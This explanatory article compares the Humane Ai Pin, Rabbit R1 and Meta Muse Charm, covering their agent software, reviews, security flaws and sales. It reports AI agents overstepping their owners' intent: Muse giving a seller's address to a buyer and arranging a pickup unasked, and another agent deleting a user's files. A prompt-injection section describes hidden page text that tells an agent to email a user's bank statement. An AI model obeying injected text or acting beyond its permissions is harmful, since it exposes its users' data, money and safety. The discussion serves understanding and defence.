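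Some people doubted that the LAM was what Rabbit had described. In the months after launch, people who had obtained some of Rabbit's code reported that the connections to Uber and the others ran on scripts written with Playwright, a free tool from Microsoft that programmers use to test websites. A script is a fixed list of instructions, such as "click the box marked *Where to?*, type the address, click the first result". It can't adapt, so if Uber renames the box, the script stops working until a programmer repairs it. Rabbit stood by its description of the LAM.

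Finding Playwright in the code doesn't show whether the software is an AI agent or a script. Any agent that uses a website needs a tool to do the clicking, and many use Playwright. An agent uses a model to choose each click based on the current page, whereas a script follows steps a programmer wrote in advance.

The short list of services is better evidence. A model that had learned to use apps in general should have been able to try a fifth one with little extra work, whereas scripts have to be written for each service. Rabbit might have had other reasons to start with so few, such as the difficulty of handling logins safely. Still, the R1 that buyers received in spring 2024 behaved more like a set of scripts than like the general system Rabbit had advertised.

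Rabbit's later releases came closer to the promise:

- **LAM Playground** (October 2024) let the owner ask for a task on almost any website. A model looked at each page and chose what to click, and the owner could watch it work in the rabbithole. It was slow and often got stuck.
- **Teach mode** (November 2024) let the owner demonstrate a task in a browser and add notes, after which the R1 could repeat it on request.
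- **rabbitOS 2** (September 2025) replaced the old menus with a stack of cards. It also added "creations", which are small games and tools that an owner describes aloud and Rabbit's AI then programs.

Rabbit released the Playground about five months after the R1, which also suggests that the original LAM was not general. If it had been, Rabbit probably wouldn't have needed a separate product to work on other websites.

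An R1 running rabbitOS 2 can answer questions, identify objects through its camera, translate conversations, record and summarise meetings, run creations, and attempt tasks on websites. It can do far more than it could at launch, and owners didn't have to buy new hardware because most of the software is on Rabbit's servers. As of late 2026, all of these features still depend on Rabbit keeping those servers running.

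### How Muse carries out a task

Muse does most of its work on the user's own virtual machine. Axios notes that the user can see the browser Muse uses there, which is useful for finding out where a job went wrong.

When a Charm owner asks for something, Muse makes a plan, then carries it out through an app the owner has connected, such as Gmail, or by opening a website and filling in the forms. Connected apps are usually more reliable because Muse receives the data directly instead of having to navigate a page built for people.

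A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine. According to Meta (2026), nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. If Muse tries to send an email, Sentinel can allow it, block it or ask the owner first. The owner can limit a permission to one service, one purchase or a set length of time, and can let Muse read email but not send it.

Muse asks the owner before taking sensitive actions but goes ahead with minor ones the owner has already authorised. It doesn't ask about every step because, Meta's executives told Axios, people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. Limiting requests matters more on the Charm than on a phone, because it's easy to tap "approve" on a tiny screen without thinking.

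Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a single-use card number, so Muse doesn't have access to the owner's real card details. The system stores passwords separately and can enter them into a website without revealing them to Muse. The owner can read a list of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

Muse launched in September 2026 on Muse Spark, a model Meta developed itself. A stronger model, Muse Wonder, followed on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that the new model will "soon" power parts of the agent, first for paying subscribers, and that Meta will later use it to develop specialised models for everybody. Two people with identical Charms may therefore get different results if only one of them pays for Muse.

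Meta says its Muse Wonder model is better at remembering relevant details about a user and at trying another approach when the first one fails. Both abilities would help an agent that works for hours without supervision.

People have done some of the work that users might credit to the software. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Meta was testing phone calls placed from a call centre on behalf of Muse users. According to an internal comment, outsiders might conclude that Meta's AI was "not good enough so they still need humans". *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes contractors making some of the calls. The test suggests that Meta wasn't ready to leave every call to the software two months before it opened AI calling to subscribers in November.

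### How well does Muse work?

The Charm runs the same agent as the phone app, so tests of the app are the best available guide to what the Charm can do, though they don't cover its microphones or mobile connection.

Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, was impressed. Radochia collects old electronics and told Muse to search eBay twice a day for good deals. The first list included items in bad condition or of the wrong kind. Radochia then asked for only fixed-price items that were new in the box or in excellent condition, sorted by newest. After that, Radochia reports, the search "worked perfectly" and saved about half an hour each evening. Muse also went through Radochia's inbox and found an important message Radochia had missed.

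All this used about 6% of the free weekly allowance per day, or 42% over a week, so a Charm owner who runs a few similar jobs should stay within the free limit.

Another writer gave Muse harder work and had worse luck. The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026) summarises the results of nine tasks, of which Muse managed three. It sorted an inbox into a daily digest, found an unused subscription on a credit card statement, and gave sensible if obvious advice about a resting heart rate. The six failures were more varied:

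| Task | What stopped Muse |
|---|---|
| Organising a birthday party at a trampoline park | Too many decisions that needed human judgement |
| Filling in a school sign-up form | A Google login |
| Following a Girl Scouts discussion | The discussion was in WhatsApp, which Muse couldn't read |
| Renewing a Girl Scouts membership | The payment page timed out |
| Booking an annual medical check-up | An insurance verification step |
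| Ordering cookies to match a menstrual cycle | Period-tracking apps don't connect to Muse |

Only the party was clearly too hard for the AI. In the other five cases, Muse could probably have worked out what to do, but it couldn't get the information or was blocked by a website. The WhatsApp failure is surprising, since Meta owns WhatsApp and lets people talk to Muse in it, but Muse evidently can't read the user's other chats there.

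Muse has also done more than its user expected. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who used Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the man's address and arranged a pickup, but the man didn't realise that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or the man had already granted them. This failure differs from Muse being unable to submit a form, because Muse negotiated the sale successfully.

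These are the experiences of three people. The most relevant larger test is from the payments company Visa (2026), which gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks each, such as choosing a television or a laptop. Another AI played the customer, mentioning some of its needs and revealing the rest only if the model asked. To pass, a model had to discover all the requirements and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if nothing was suitable.

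Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that Muse Wonder tied with a version of Google's Gemini for first place, passing 82% of the time. A Claude agent passed 76% of the time and an OpenAI agent 64%, and the average across the models was 57.2%. Each model made 45 attempts, three at each task, so Muse Wonder passed 37 of them.

Consistency was worse, with only 34.2% of tasks across all models passed on all three attempts. In 54% of failed attempts, or about 23% of all attempts, the model still bought something, either an unsuitable product or one it hadn't found out enough about to know whether it was suitable.

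Visa tested models, not the Muse app, and it hasn't yet extended the test to checkout and payment, where the Girl Scouts renewal failed. The 82% score is also for Muse Wonder, which free users may not have, so a Charm owner on the free plan could do worse than the score suggests. But owners approve each purchase and should catch some of the bad ones.

### One request on all three devices

Suppose someone wants a pair of headphones that costs $250, and says, "Tell me when these drop below $200, then buy them."

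The Ai Pin could send the request to a language model and perhaps read out the current price from a web search. It couldn't keep checking the price, and none of its launch partners was a shop that could take the order. The wearer would have had to ask again every day, then buy the headphones on a phone or computer.

**R1.** At launch, the R1 could do little more than the pin, since none of its four services sold headphones in this way. It could look up the price and show it on the screen. With LAM Playground, the owner could send the R1 to the shop's website to read the price. With teach mode, the owner could show it the steps once and have it repeat them. But the owner still had to remember to ask, and the agent might get stuck on a pop-up or a test meant to keep out bots.

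**Muse Charm.** TechSpot lists price-drop alerts among the functions that Meta advertises for the Charm, and the full job should go like this:

1. The owner shows the headphones to the camera and makes the request. Muse identifies the model and may ask which colour the owner wants.
2. On its virtual machine, Muse checks the price at intervals. The Charm can be switched off in the meantime.
3. When the price reaches $189, say, Muse alerts the owner and asks for approval.
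4. The owner approves, and Muse pays with a one-time card number from Link.
5. If the price drops again soon afterwards, Link's purchase protection may cover the difference, provided the purchase is eligible.

Nobody has published a test of this whole sequence on a Charm. Radochia's twice-daily eBay search shows that the checking works, at least on one website, and how it can go wrong. Without further instructions, Muse might report a used pair at $150, or a similar model with a slightly different name. The owner would quickly notice the mistake in a list on a phone, but might miss it when the Charm announces that the headphones are now under $200.

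Scheduled checking is the largest improvement over the older devices, and it depends as much on how Meta built the service as on a capable model. Websites have tracked Amazon prices for well over a decade. Humane could have offered something similar in 2024 if its software had been able to run tasks on a schedule.

### Did the older devices come too early?

Defenders of the Ai Pin and the R1 can argue that the idea was sound but the AI wasn't ready. Agents were certainly weak in early 2024. *WebArena* (Zhou et al., 2023) tested a GPT-4 agent on 812 tasks across working copies of an online shop, a forum and other websites. The agent completed about 14% of the tasks, while people completed about 78%. *OSWorld* (Xie et al.), released in April 2024, the month the first pins shipped, was a similar test using ordinary computer programs. The best model completed about 12% of the tasks, compared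 with 72% for people.

A general agent for the R1 would therefore have failed at most of the tasks its owners gave it. That would be a good reason for Rabbit to have used scripts instead, if it did.

Agents have improved quickly since then. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, scored 38% on OSWorld in January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61% on a revised version that September. Nearly any agent of 2024 would have failed the shopping tasks that Muse Wonder passed in 2026, because they required a conversation, a search and a decision in a row. Agents still have trouble on live websites. Hale (2026) reported in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* in September that they weren't very good at browsing on their own.

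The argument therefore works well for the R1, whose main selling point was an agent, but less well for the Ai Pin. Most of the pin's failures in reviews involved ordinary voice assistant tasks, such as weather, music and timers, which phones could already do in 2024.

Better models also leave several problems in place, and the Charm could have any of them.

A faster model shortens the time it takes to produce an answer, but the recording still has to travel to a server and the reply has to come back, and a weak mobile signal slows both. Agents add more delay because they work through many pages. If a booking takes 20 steps at three seconds each, the owner waits a minute. Muse avoids this wait by working in the background, which is fine for tracking a price but doesn't help someone at a bus stop who wants to know whether the next bus goes to the station.

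Speech is harder to judge. Recognition has improved since 2024, and a good model can often guess a misheard word from the rest of the sentence, but not a surname or a street number, where several answers would make sense. No model can recover a word that a passing lorry drowned out. The owner may also not want to say the request aloud. Someone booking a medical appointment on a crowded train will probably prefer to type.

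The lack of a good screen may be the most lasting problem, because capable agents produce more for their owners to check. A spoken answer is enough for "what's the weather?", but a list of twelve old computers on eBay, with photographs and prices, is nearly useless when read aloud. Radochia could improve the eBay search only after looking through the first results and seeing what was wrong with them. In the Visa test, the five models that uncovered the most about what the customer needed passed 70% of the time, against 44% for the five that uncovered the least, so a good shopping agent asks a lot of questions. A customer can skim these on a phone and answer in a few taps, but the same exchange could take several minutes of talking on a Charm.

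Websites can also refuse to cooperate with agents. The restaurant booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use them, according to Axios. A Charm owner who asks Muse to book a table through Resy could therefore lose the account, however good the model is. Rabbit had the same problem in 2024, when its browser sessions worked only as long as Uber and the other services tolerated them. Meta is large enough to negotiate with such companies, and its payments arrangement with Stripe is an example of what they might agree to. But some of them compete with Meta or fear losing direct contact with their customers, so they have little reason to help its agent.

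## What are the risks of giving such a device your accounts, camera and money?

The Charm is the riskiest of the three because its agent can do the most. Someone who took over an Ai Pin might have sent messages as the wearer or looked at photographs, but with a Muse agent they could, depending on its permissions, read years of email, write to the owner's contacts and try to buy things. Most of this access is on Meta's servers, so an attacker may not need to steal the Charm itself.

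| | Ai Pin | R1 | Muse Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts listening when | The wearer touches it | The owner holds down a button | The owner presses a button |
| Sign that the camera is in use | A light on the front | The camera turns outwards | No light in TechSpot's description |
| Lock | Passcode | No fingerprint sensor | Fingerprint sensor |
| Accounts it could use at launch | Contacts, Tidal | Uber, DoorDash, Spotify, Midjourney | Email, calendar, other connected apps, websites |
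| Spending at launch | None | Rides and food, once the owner confirmed | Purchases, once the owner approves |

The Humane Ai Pin had a light that came on whenever its camera or microphones were active. Humane said that a separate chip controlled the light and that tampering with it would make the pin stop working. The R1's rotating camera gave people nearby a similar clue, if they knew what to look for.

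### If someone else picks it up

A fingerprint sensor should stop a stranger who finds a Charm from talking to its owner's agent, but it may not protect a device that is already unlocked. Meta requires approval for purchases, but it may not require a new fingerprint each time. If the Charm stays unlocked for several minutes, someone who grabs it during that time might be able to approve an order.

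Humane and Rabbit let owners disable a lost device from a website. TechSpot mentions no remote lock for the Charm, though Meta may well have one. The owner of a lost Charm can at least open Muse on a phone and withdraw the agent's permissions, because the agent isn't on the device.

### The keys in Rabbit's code

The R1's worst security problem was that Rabbit's programmers had written service keys directly into the company's source code, so anybody who could read the code could use them. A service key is a long password that one company's software uses to identify itself to another's. In June 2024 Rabbitude, a group of outside developers who studied the R1, announced that it had obtained the code on 16 May and found working keys in it.

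The keys opened Rabbit's accounts with ElevenLabs, which produced the R1's voice; Microsoft's Azure, which had handled speech recognition; Google Maps; and the review site Yelp. The ElevenLabs key was the most dangerous. According to Rabbitude, its holder could access every reply that any R1 had ever spoken, change the replies or stop the devices from working.

Spoken replies can be very personal. If an owner asked about the side effects of an antidepressant, or asked for a summary of a lawyer's letter they had photographed, the answer would probably reveal the question.

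Rabbitude accused Rabbit of knowing about the keys for a month and leaving them in place. Rabbit said it had learned of the alleged breach on 25 June and knew of no leaked customer data or compromise of its systems. It cancelled the four keys, but Rabbitude then revealed a fifth, for an email service, and used it to send messages from a Rabbit address. Rabbit later blamed an employee for leaking the keys and said the person no longer worked there. A leak by an employee may explain how the group got the code, but not why the keys were in it or why one of them gave access to so much.

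In July 2024 Rabbit disclosed another fault, affecting people who sold, lost or gave away an R1. The device's logs included the pairing data that linked it to its owner's account, and there was no factory reset to erase them. A new owner with enough technical skill could have extracted this data and used it to read the previous owner's rabbithole journal, which held saved notes and pictures. Rabbit's update added a factory reset, reduced the logs and stopped pairing data from opening the journal. The company said it had no sign that anyone had misused the data.

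### Why Meta suspended sharing in Muse

Muse had its own security problem six weeks before the Charm went on sale. Users could share a conversation, or something Muse had made for them, with a link that worked for anyone who had it. Each link contained a random identifier too long to guess. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* explains how researchers at the security firm Claroc found the links anyway.

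Muse put the identifier and a title describing the conversation in the hostname, the part of a web address that names the site. Before a browser can open a page, it has to look up the hostname in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. Some companies record these lookups and sell access to searchable archives of them. Claroc searched one archive for the domain Muse used and found more than 6,800 shared links, with their titles and identifiers. The lookups wouldn't have included the identifiers if Meta had put them after the hostname.

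Claroc's researchers opened a few hundred of the pages, without needing a Meta account. Most held nothing remarkable, but a few looked private:

- a small-business owner's loan application
- a marketing company's revenue review, marked for its chief executive
- a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages and income
- notes for a confidential recruitment call with an AI lab, including the time and a contact's name

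Nobody knows how many people this affected. One person may have created dozens of links, and some users may have been happy for anyone to read theirs. Claroc didn't contact the people named in the documents. But 6,800 could also be too low, since a link nobody opened would leave no lookup to record. The firm found no evidence of misuse but couldn't tell whether anyone else had discovered the links first.

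Claroc told Meta about the flaw on 8 October 2026, and by 21 October Meta had paused sharing. Muse spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the company would review the report and "consider changes to how these links can be discovered". Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) adds that 40 pages tested after the suspension no longer opened, although their addresses stayed in the DNS records. Meta can't easily erase those, so people may still be able to read the titles, which often revealed what a conversation was about.

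The flaw exposed less than Rabbit's keys did, because it involved only conversations that people had chosen to share. But Meta, despite having far more experience, made a similar mistake to Rabbit's. Both companies protected data with a secret and then put the secret where outsiders could read it.

### What is prompt injection?

An attacker doesn't need a password if the agent will follow the attacker's instructions. Prompt injection is text on a web page or in a message that an AI mistakes for an instruction from its user. Suppose a Charm owner asks Muse to compare local plumbers, and one plumber's website contains an instruction for AI assistants to find the user's latest bank statement and email it to a certain address. If the instruction is in white text on a white background, an agent reading the page would still see it even though the owner wouldn't.

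The attack is possible because a language model receives the owner's request and the contents of the page as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the owner's words priority, and this works most of the time, but a model can still treat text from the page as an instruction. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues used hidden text on a web page to make Microsoft's Bing chatbot try to extract personal details from its user. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved.

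A low success rate can still be worthwhile for an attacker. If hidden text fools an agent once in a thousand attempts and a million agents read it, the attack works about a thousand times.

The damage depends on what the AI can do. If the plumber's trick works on an assistant that only answers questions, the owner gets a bad answer. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that the serious danger comes when a system can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. An agent with a connected inbox and a web browser meets all three conditions. If it can also pay, an attacker may try to get money directly, for instance by getting it to place an order with a different shop.

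At launch the Ai Pin couldn't read email or buy anything, so it offered an attacker little. The R1 was more exposed because it could use Uber and DoorDash accounts with payment cards attached, but it used few other sites. Muse can visit almost any site and read messages from anyone who knows the owner's email address. The Charm's camera gives attackers another route, since a poster or menu can also contain text written for an AI.

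Meta's main defence is Sentinel, which can block Muse's online actions if Muse has been tricked. An injected instruction also can't make Muse reveal a password, because Muse can't read the "secure credential store" that holds passwords, which Zuckerberg describes in ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

These are sensible precautions, and Rabbit had nothing as thorough in 2024. They work less well when a harmful action resembles one the owner has allowed. If Muse has permission to send email, for example, Sentinel has to determine whether the owner wanted a particular message sent. Narrow permissions make this easier. An owner who lets Muse read email but not send it blocks one of the simplest ways to get data out.

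Patrick Wardle, co-founder of the Apple security nonprofit Objective-See, is worried about a more traditional attack. He told people not to install Muse because malware already on a user's machine could exploit the agent's access and "invisibly hijack" their digital life. Charm users would still face this risk if they also have the Muse app on a phone or computer.

### Unwanted actions and purchases

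Muse can also cause trouble when nobody is attacking it. In the clearest known case, it gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer its owner's address and arranged a pickup without the owner's knowledge. The launch coverage describes no case of Muse buying something without approval, but other agents have done damage. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email, and it then deleted files from her Mac.

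Requiring the owner's approval is a good defence against an order they never asked for. It is weaker against a poor choice, such as the wrong size or an unreliable seller, because the request looks like what the owner was expecting. The Charm's small screen makes such mistakes easier to miss, and would do the same for an attack that changed only the delivery address.

Meta also has a financial interest in these purchases. *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects to profit from Muse "by taking a small fee from transactions". Muse carries no advertising, so the fee gives Meta a way to pay for the free version. Meta may therefore earn more when Muse completes a purchase than when it advises against one. There is no evidence that Muse pushes people to buy. But Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, warns in *Meta’s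 Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to serve the user's interests, which such software doesn't have. Human estate agents and lawyers often have this duty by law.

Shops may also object. Amazon has blocked Muse from its website and, according to ABC News, told Muse users that "unauthorized AI" breaks its conditions of use. Owners who want to keep an account in good standing can check the shop's rules before giving Muse the login.

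### What happens to recordings and photographs

Meta advertises the Charm as a notetaker but, according to TechSpot, hasn't said how long it keeps the audio from meetings. The launch coverage gives no retention period for photographs either. A recording of a business meeting could contain salaries, customers' names and remarks about absent colleagues, so this is a serious omission in a product already on sale.

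Meta's rules for its smart glasses suggest how it might handle recordings from the Charm, although they may not apply to it. Meta's *AI GLASSES LEGAL* says that the company stores voice recordings for up to a year and deletes accidental ones within 90 days of detecting them. Trained reviewers may listen to stored recordings to help improve Meta's products. Owners of Ray-Ban Stories, the first model, can turn storage off, and Meta then deletes each recording as soon as it has processed it. Meta removed that choice from the newer Ray-Ban Meta glasses in 2025, leaving owners to delete recordings themselves.

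Fried reports that Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they turn this off. Those interactions presumably include photographs and recordings sent to Muse, so a new Charm owner who objects should change the setting before using the device. Some of Muse's privacy protections don't extend to the separate Meta AI app, where Charm owners activate their mobile service, so questions typed into that app's own assistant may come under different rules.

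Turning off training doesn't stop Meta from holding the data. The company is working on a confidential mode that would prevent even Meta from seeing inside a user's virtual machine, and Axios reported in September that Meta hoped to release it by the end of 2026. If the mode works as described, it would answer much of the criticism about Meta's own access.

Until then, owners have to trust the company, and some experts don't. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted by ABC News, would not trust Meta "with this level of access" because of its record on user data. Zuckerberg says Meta designed Muse for privacy and security "from the ground up". In Britain, where Muse has also launched, data regulators are watching where users' information goes, according to TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*.

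### People who didn't buy one

Only the owner of a Charm can read its settings and decide what to share. A colleague across the table may not know that the small object with a cartoon on it is recording.

Meta's smart glasses have already caused disputes about camera privacy. Their recording light comes on when the wearer takes a photo or video to keep, but not every time the AI uses the camera. Anthony Kimery criticises this in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*, because the AI can analyse a scene without showing a light to the people in it. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2026) defends the choice by arguing that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI request. Meta promises other protections for AI use, such as removing details that identify people.

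Meta's solution requires bystanders to trust processing they can't observe, whereas anyone can see a light, though Meta is probably right that people learn to ignore a constant signal. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, told Axios that confidential processing "doesn't solve the problem" of putting surveillance systems into everyday devices. Such processing controls who can see the data after it is collected, but a bystander may not have wanted to be recorded at all. The woman in CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* said she "had no say".

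The glasses have also recorded people by accident. In October 2026 an owner said that three pairs had captured conversations without anyone saying the wake phrase, "Hey Meta", and several other owners described similar problems. Meta told Android Authority that it had resolved the issue and that people could delete their voice logs (Keverenge, 2026, *Big surprise*), but it explained little about the cause.

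The Charm should be less prone to this fault because its owner presses a button to wake it. Photographing someone secretly is also harder with a handheld device than with glasses. Meetings are the greater concern, since one press may start an hour-long recording. About a dozen American states, including California, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. A Charm owner who wants notes from a meeting there has to ask the others first, whatever Meta's settings allow.

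## How was each device sold, and how limited was the supply?

Humane and Rabbit took orders for devices that no independent reviewer had tested, then delivered them months later. Meta opened orders for the Charm two days before it reached stores. Of the three companies, only Rabbit announced how many units it was selling at a time.

| | Ai Pin | R1 | Muse Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders opened | 16 November 2023 | 9 January 2024 | 1 December 2026 |
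| First buyers received it | Mid-April 2024 | Late April 2024 | From 3 December 2026 in stores |
| Shortest wait | Nearly five months | About three and a half months | Two days |
| Where people could buy it at first | Humane's website | Rabbit's website | Muse's chat, then Meta Lab stores |
| Announced quantity | None | Batches of 10,000 | None in the launch coverage |

### The R1's batches

Rabbit sold the R1 in numbered batches of fixed size, each with its own delivery date. The first 10,000 sold within a day of the device's announcement at CES. Rabbit wrote on X that its staff would have been happy to sell 500 on launch day.

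The second batch of R1s sold out almost as quickly as the first, according to The Verge's *Rabbit sells out two batches of 10,000 R1 pocket AI companions*. The Decoder's *Rabbit's R1 AI first hardware sold out the first three batches* (2024) reported that three batches sold out in four days.

| Batch | Running total | Sold out | Expected delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | Within one day | March 2024 |
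| Second | 20,000 | Within two days | April to May 2024 |
| Third | 30,000 | Within four days | Between May and July 2024 |

Because the batches were the same size, the time each one took to sell out is a rough measure of demand. The third took about twice as long as either of the others, so orders were probably slowing before the first week was over, which is normal because the keenest buyers order first. Rabbit said later in January that it had sold five batches, or 50,000 units, and Lyu eventually put the total at about 100,000.

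Rabbit also kept taking orders from Americans throughout that first week, even after the R1 "sold out." BGR's *Rabbit r1 AI Gadget Is Now Sold Out* pointed out that anyone could still preorder one at the same price and receive it later. The first batch was only for buyers in the United States, so people elsewhere had to wait anyway.

Rabbit missed its March shipping date by a few weeks. Reviews appeared soon after the first deliveries, so buyers in the third batch could read them after ordering but before their R1 arrived.

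Rabbit and Perplexity announced on 18 January 2024 that the first 100,000 R1 buyers would get a free year of Perplexity Pro. Rabbit had sold at least 30,000 R1s by then, so the offer can't explain those early sales. But it makes later orders harder to interpret, because the subscription was worth enough that some buyers may have treated the R1 as a free extra.

### The Ai Pin's preorders

Humane opened orders a week after presenting the finished pin in November 2023. It offered priority delivery to people who had signed up early. It first promised to ship in early 2024, then in March, and finally on 11 April. During the wait, Rabbit announced a rival gadget at less than a third of the price.

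Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 pins in the first year, according to The New York Times, but had received about 10,000 orders by early April 2024. The recall of about 10,500 charging cases later that year supports an order count of roughly that size, since the pin came with a case. There is no public figure for how many pins Humane built, so it is unknown how many went unsold.

Rabbit and Humane each had about 10,000 orders before anyone had reviewed their products. That was far more than the 500 Rabbit had hoped for, but only a tenth of Humane's target. Humane had taken more money, about $7 million at the launch price compared with Rabbit's $2 million. But investors had put more than $200 million into Humane and only about $30 million into Rabbit, so Humane needed far larger sales to justify what it had spent.

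Rabbit found 10,000 buyers in one day, while Humane took nearly five months to find as many. The difference probably reflects the pin's higher price and compulsory subscription, as well as the appeal of each company's pitch.

### How Meta sells the Charm

The Irish Times' *‘There’s nothing like it’* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised in September that the Charm would be on sale by Christmas. Meta took no preorders in the next ten weeks.

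When orders opened on 1 December, buyers asked the agent in the Muse app for a Charm, then approved the order it prepared in the chat. Park found that day that Meta's website didn't yet sell the device or give a shipping date. Meta has since added a "Shop" link next to the $299 price on its product page, so people can apparently now order online without the agent.

The Charm reached Meta Lab stores, the company's own shops, on 3 December. Customers there can hold the device before they pay, which the first Ai Pin and R1 buyers couldn't do. But Meta had only a handful of these shops in 2025, and most Americans don't live near one. By contrast, opticians and electronics chains also sell Meta's smart glasses.

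Buyers have to be in the United States and at least 18 years old. Gizchina reports that Meta hasn't announced a European launch.

Charm buyers also had slightly more information than the people who ordered an R1 in January 2024. The first 30,000 R1 buyers had no reviews to read, but Bloomberg's Mark Gurman published a review of the Charm on the day orders opened, after using one for a week.

The Information's *Meta Bets on $300 Muse Charm to Boost AI Hardware Business* reported before the launch that Meta planned to offer buyers subsidies, citing a person familiar with the plans. That person may have meant the free year of Verizon service, since the launch coverage describes no discount on the device itself. A subsidy would make early sales a weaker guide to how many people will pay the full cost later.

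### Did Meta limit the supply?

Nothing so far indicates that Meta called the Charm's supply limited. Neither TechSpot nor Gizchina mentions a number of units, a waiting list, a limit per customer or a sell-out. Gizchina describes the first release as "limited", meaning limited to the United States.

It is hard to judge demand from the Charm's availability without knowing how many Meta made. The device could sell out next week whether Meta made 5,000 or 500,000. If it stayed in stock until spring, demand might be weak, or Meta might have made plenty because it expected a busy Christmas.

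Meta's accounts probably won't settle the question. Sales of 100,000 Charms, the number Humane hoped to reach with the pin, would bring in about $30 million. Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and glasses, has had revenue of around $1 billion in recent Christmas quarters. The Charm would account for about 3% of that, little enough that Meta could leave it out of its published results unnoticed.

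Some people who buy a Charm in December will give it as a gift, so December sales will partly reflect what givers thought of the idea rather than whether recipients wanted the device. Since Meta offers free returns, the number of Charms sent back in January may be more informative than December sales.

### Why start with a small run?

A small first run limits how much a company can lose on a product that people may not want. Suppose a gadget costs $150 to make. If a company builds 100,000 and sells only 10,000, it is left with unsold stock that cost $13.5 million. If it builds 10,000 at a time, it risks $1.5 million on each batch. Preorders reduce the risk further, because the company knows how many it has sold before it builds them.

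The drawback is that small runs usually cost more per unit, and customers may lose interest during a long wait.

Early buyers also tend to be forgiving. Someone who orders an unreviewed gadget within hours of its announcement probably knows that it may have faults, and may enjoy reporting them. The company can fix problems before it sells to less patient people. But it may misjudge which problems matter, because enthusiasts will put up with awkward menus or daily charging that would make most people give up.

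Selling out brings free publicity too. Rabbit's post about its first day led to several headlines, including TechSpot's *Sold out* (2024) and Notebookcheck's *Rabbit RI AI device sells out of second round of 10,000 units*, which described the device as "off to a flying start". A headline reporting 10,000 orders would have been just as accurate, but less exciting. The number of articles also made the evidence look stronger than it was, because their sales figures came from Rabbit.

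Meta needs less protection against unsold stock than a startup does. Reality Labs lost more than $17 billion in 2024, so a warehouse of unsold Charms would barely affect its results. If Meta did start with a small run, it was more likely trying to avoid the embarrassment of discounting a failed product, or to test the device before making more.

### What did the R1's sell-out show?

The R1's first three batches sold out more than three months before the reviews. Buyers had seen Rabbit's presentation and some news coverage, but they couldn't check how well the R1 ordered a taxi or how long its battery lasted. Rabbit would have sold about as many whether the finished device worked well or badly, so the sell-out wasn't evidence that it worked. The reviews that spring were poor, and by the autumn most owners weren't using their R1 every day.

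The orders showed that at least 30,000 people liked the idea enough to pay $199 for it. Freethink's *AI startup Rabbit’s R1 device sells out in 24 hours* took the first day's sales as "suggesting there is a market" for technology that saves people from working through individual apps. That was reasonable, but people can want such technology without wanting another gadget. Freethink also thought it hard to know how many people would carry a second device for this purpose.

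Thirty thousand is also a small number for a consumer product. Even if every buyer had been American, about one adult in 9,000 would have bought one. The US has enough people who follow every new AI product to buy all three batches on their own.

BGR's writer was tempted by the R1 after watching the launch but reconsidered, and remarked that other fans of AI products had been less cautious. A company that wants to sell millions of devices has to persuade such cautious people, as well as the far larger group that never watched the launch. A sell-out doesn't measure demand from either group. Sales in the months after the reviews would have been a better measure, since those buyers knew what they were getting.

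### Who buys a gadget through an AI agent?

Meta's first sales channel favoured people who already used Muse. Others could install the app and then order, but few people would do that for a device whose main purpose is to reach an agent they have never tried. Ordering in the chat also suits people comfortable letting software handle a $299 purchase. Anyone who distrusts Meta with their payment details would probably not have ordered.

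*Muse Charm launches in the US* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Meta's claim that "millions of people already use Muse". If five million of those users were in the United States, which is only a guess, Meta could sell 10,000 Charms by persuading one in 500 of them. Rabbit had no existing users, so the same number of sales would be less impressive for Meta. It would also be weak evidence that anyone outside Muse's existing audience wants a Charm.

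Placing the order gives buyers a small trial of the agent, and anyone who finds it frustrating can stop before spending anything. But the first owners may give kinder ratings than people new to Muse would, because existing users already know what it gets wrong.

According to The Information, Meta also hopes that the Charm will draw new people to Muse. Selling it to existing users may have helped, because newcomers who wanted a Charm on 1 December had to install Muse first, and some may have kept using the app without buying the device. Store sales are more likely to include people who have never used Muse, so they would be better evidence of wider interest if Meta published them separately.

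## How did reviewers and buyers receive each device, and what became of it?

Within days of the first deliveries, reviewers advised people against buying the Ai Pin and the R1. Buyers returned many of the pins, and ten months after the launch Humane sold its technology to HP and shut the pin down. Rabbit sold about ten times as many devices and kept going, but most R1 owners weren't using theirs every day by that autumn. There are no figures yet for the Charm's sales, returns or daily use, and very few people outside Meta have written about using one.

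| | Ai Pin | R1 | Muse Charm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge's score | 4 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 | None found by 5 December 2026 |
| Units sold | About 10,000 by August 2024 | About 100,000 by September 2024 | Not published |
| Best evidence of use | About 7,000 pins not returned by August 2024 | About 5,000 users, in a disputed figure from September 2024 | None yet |
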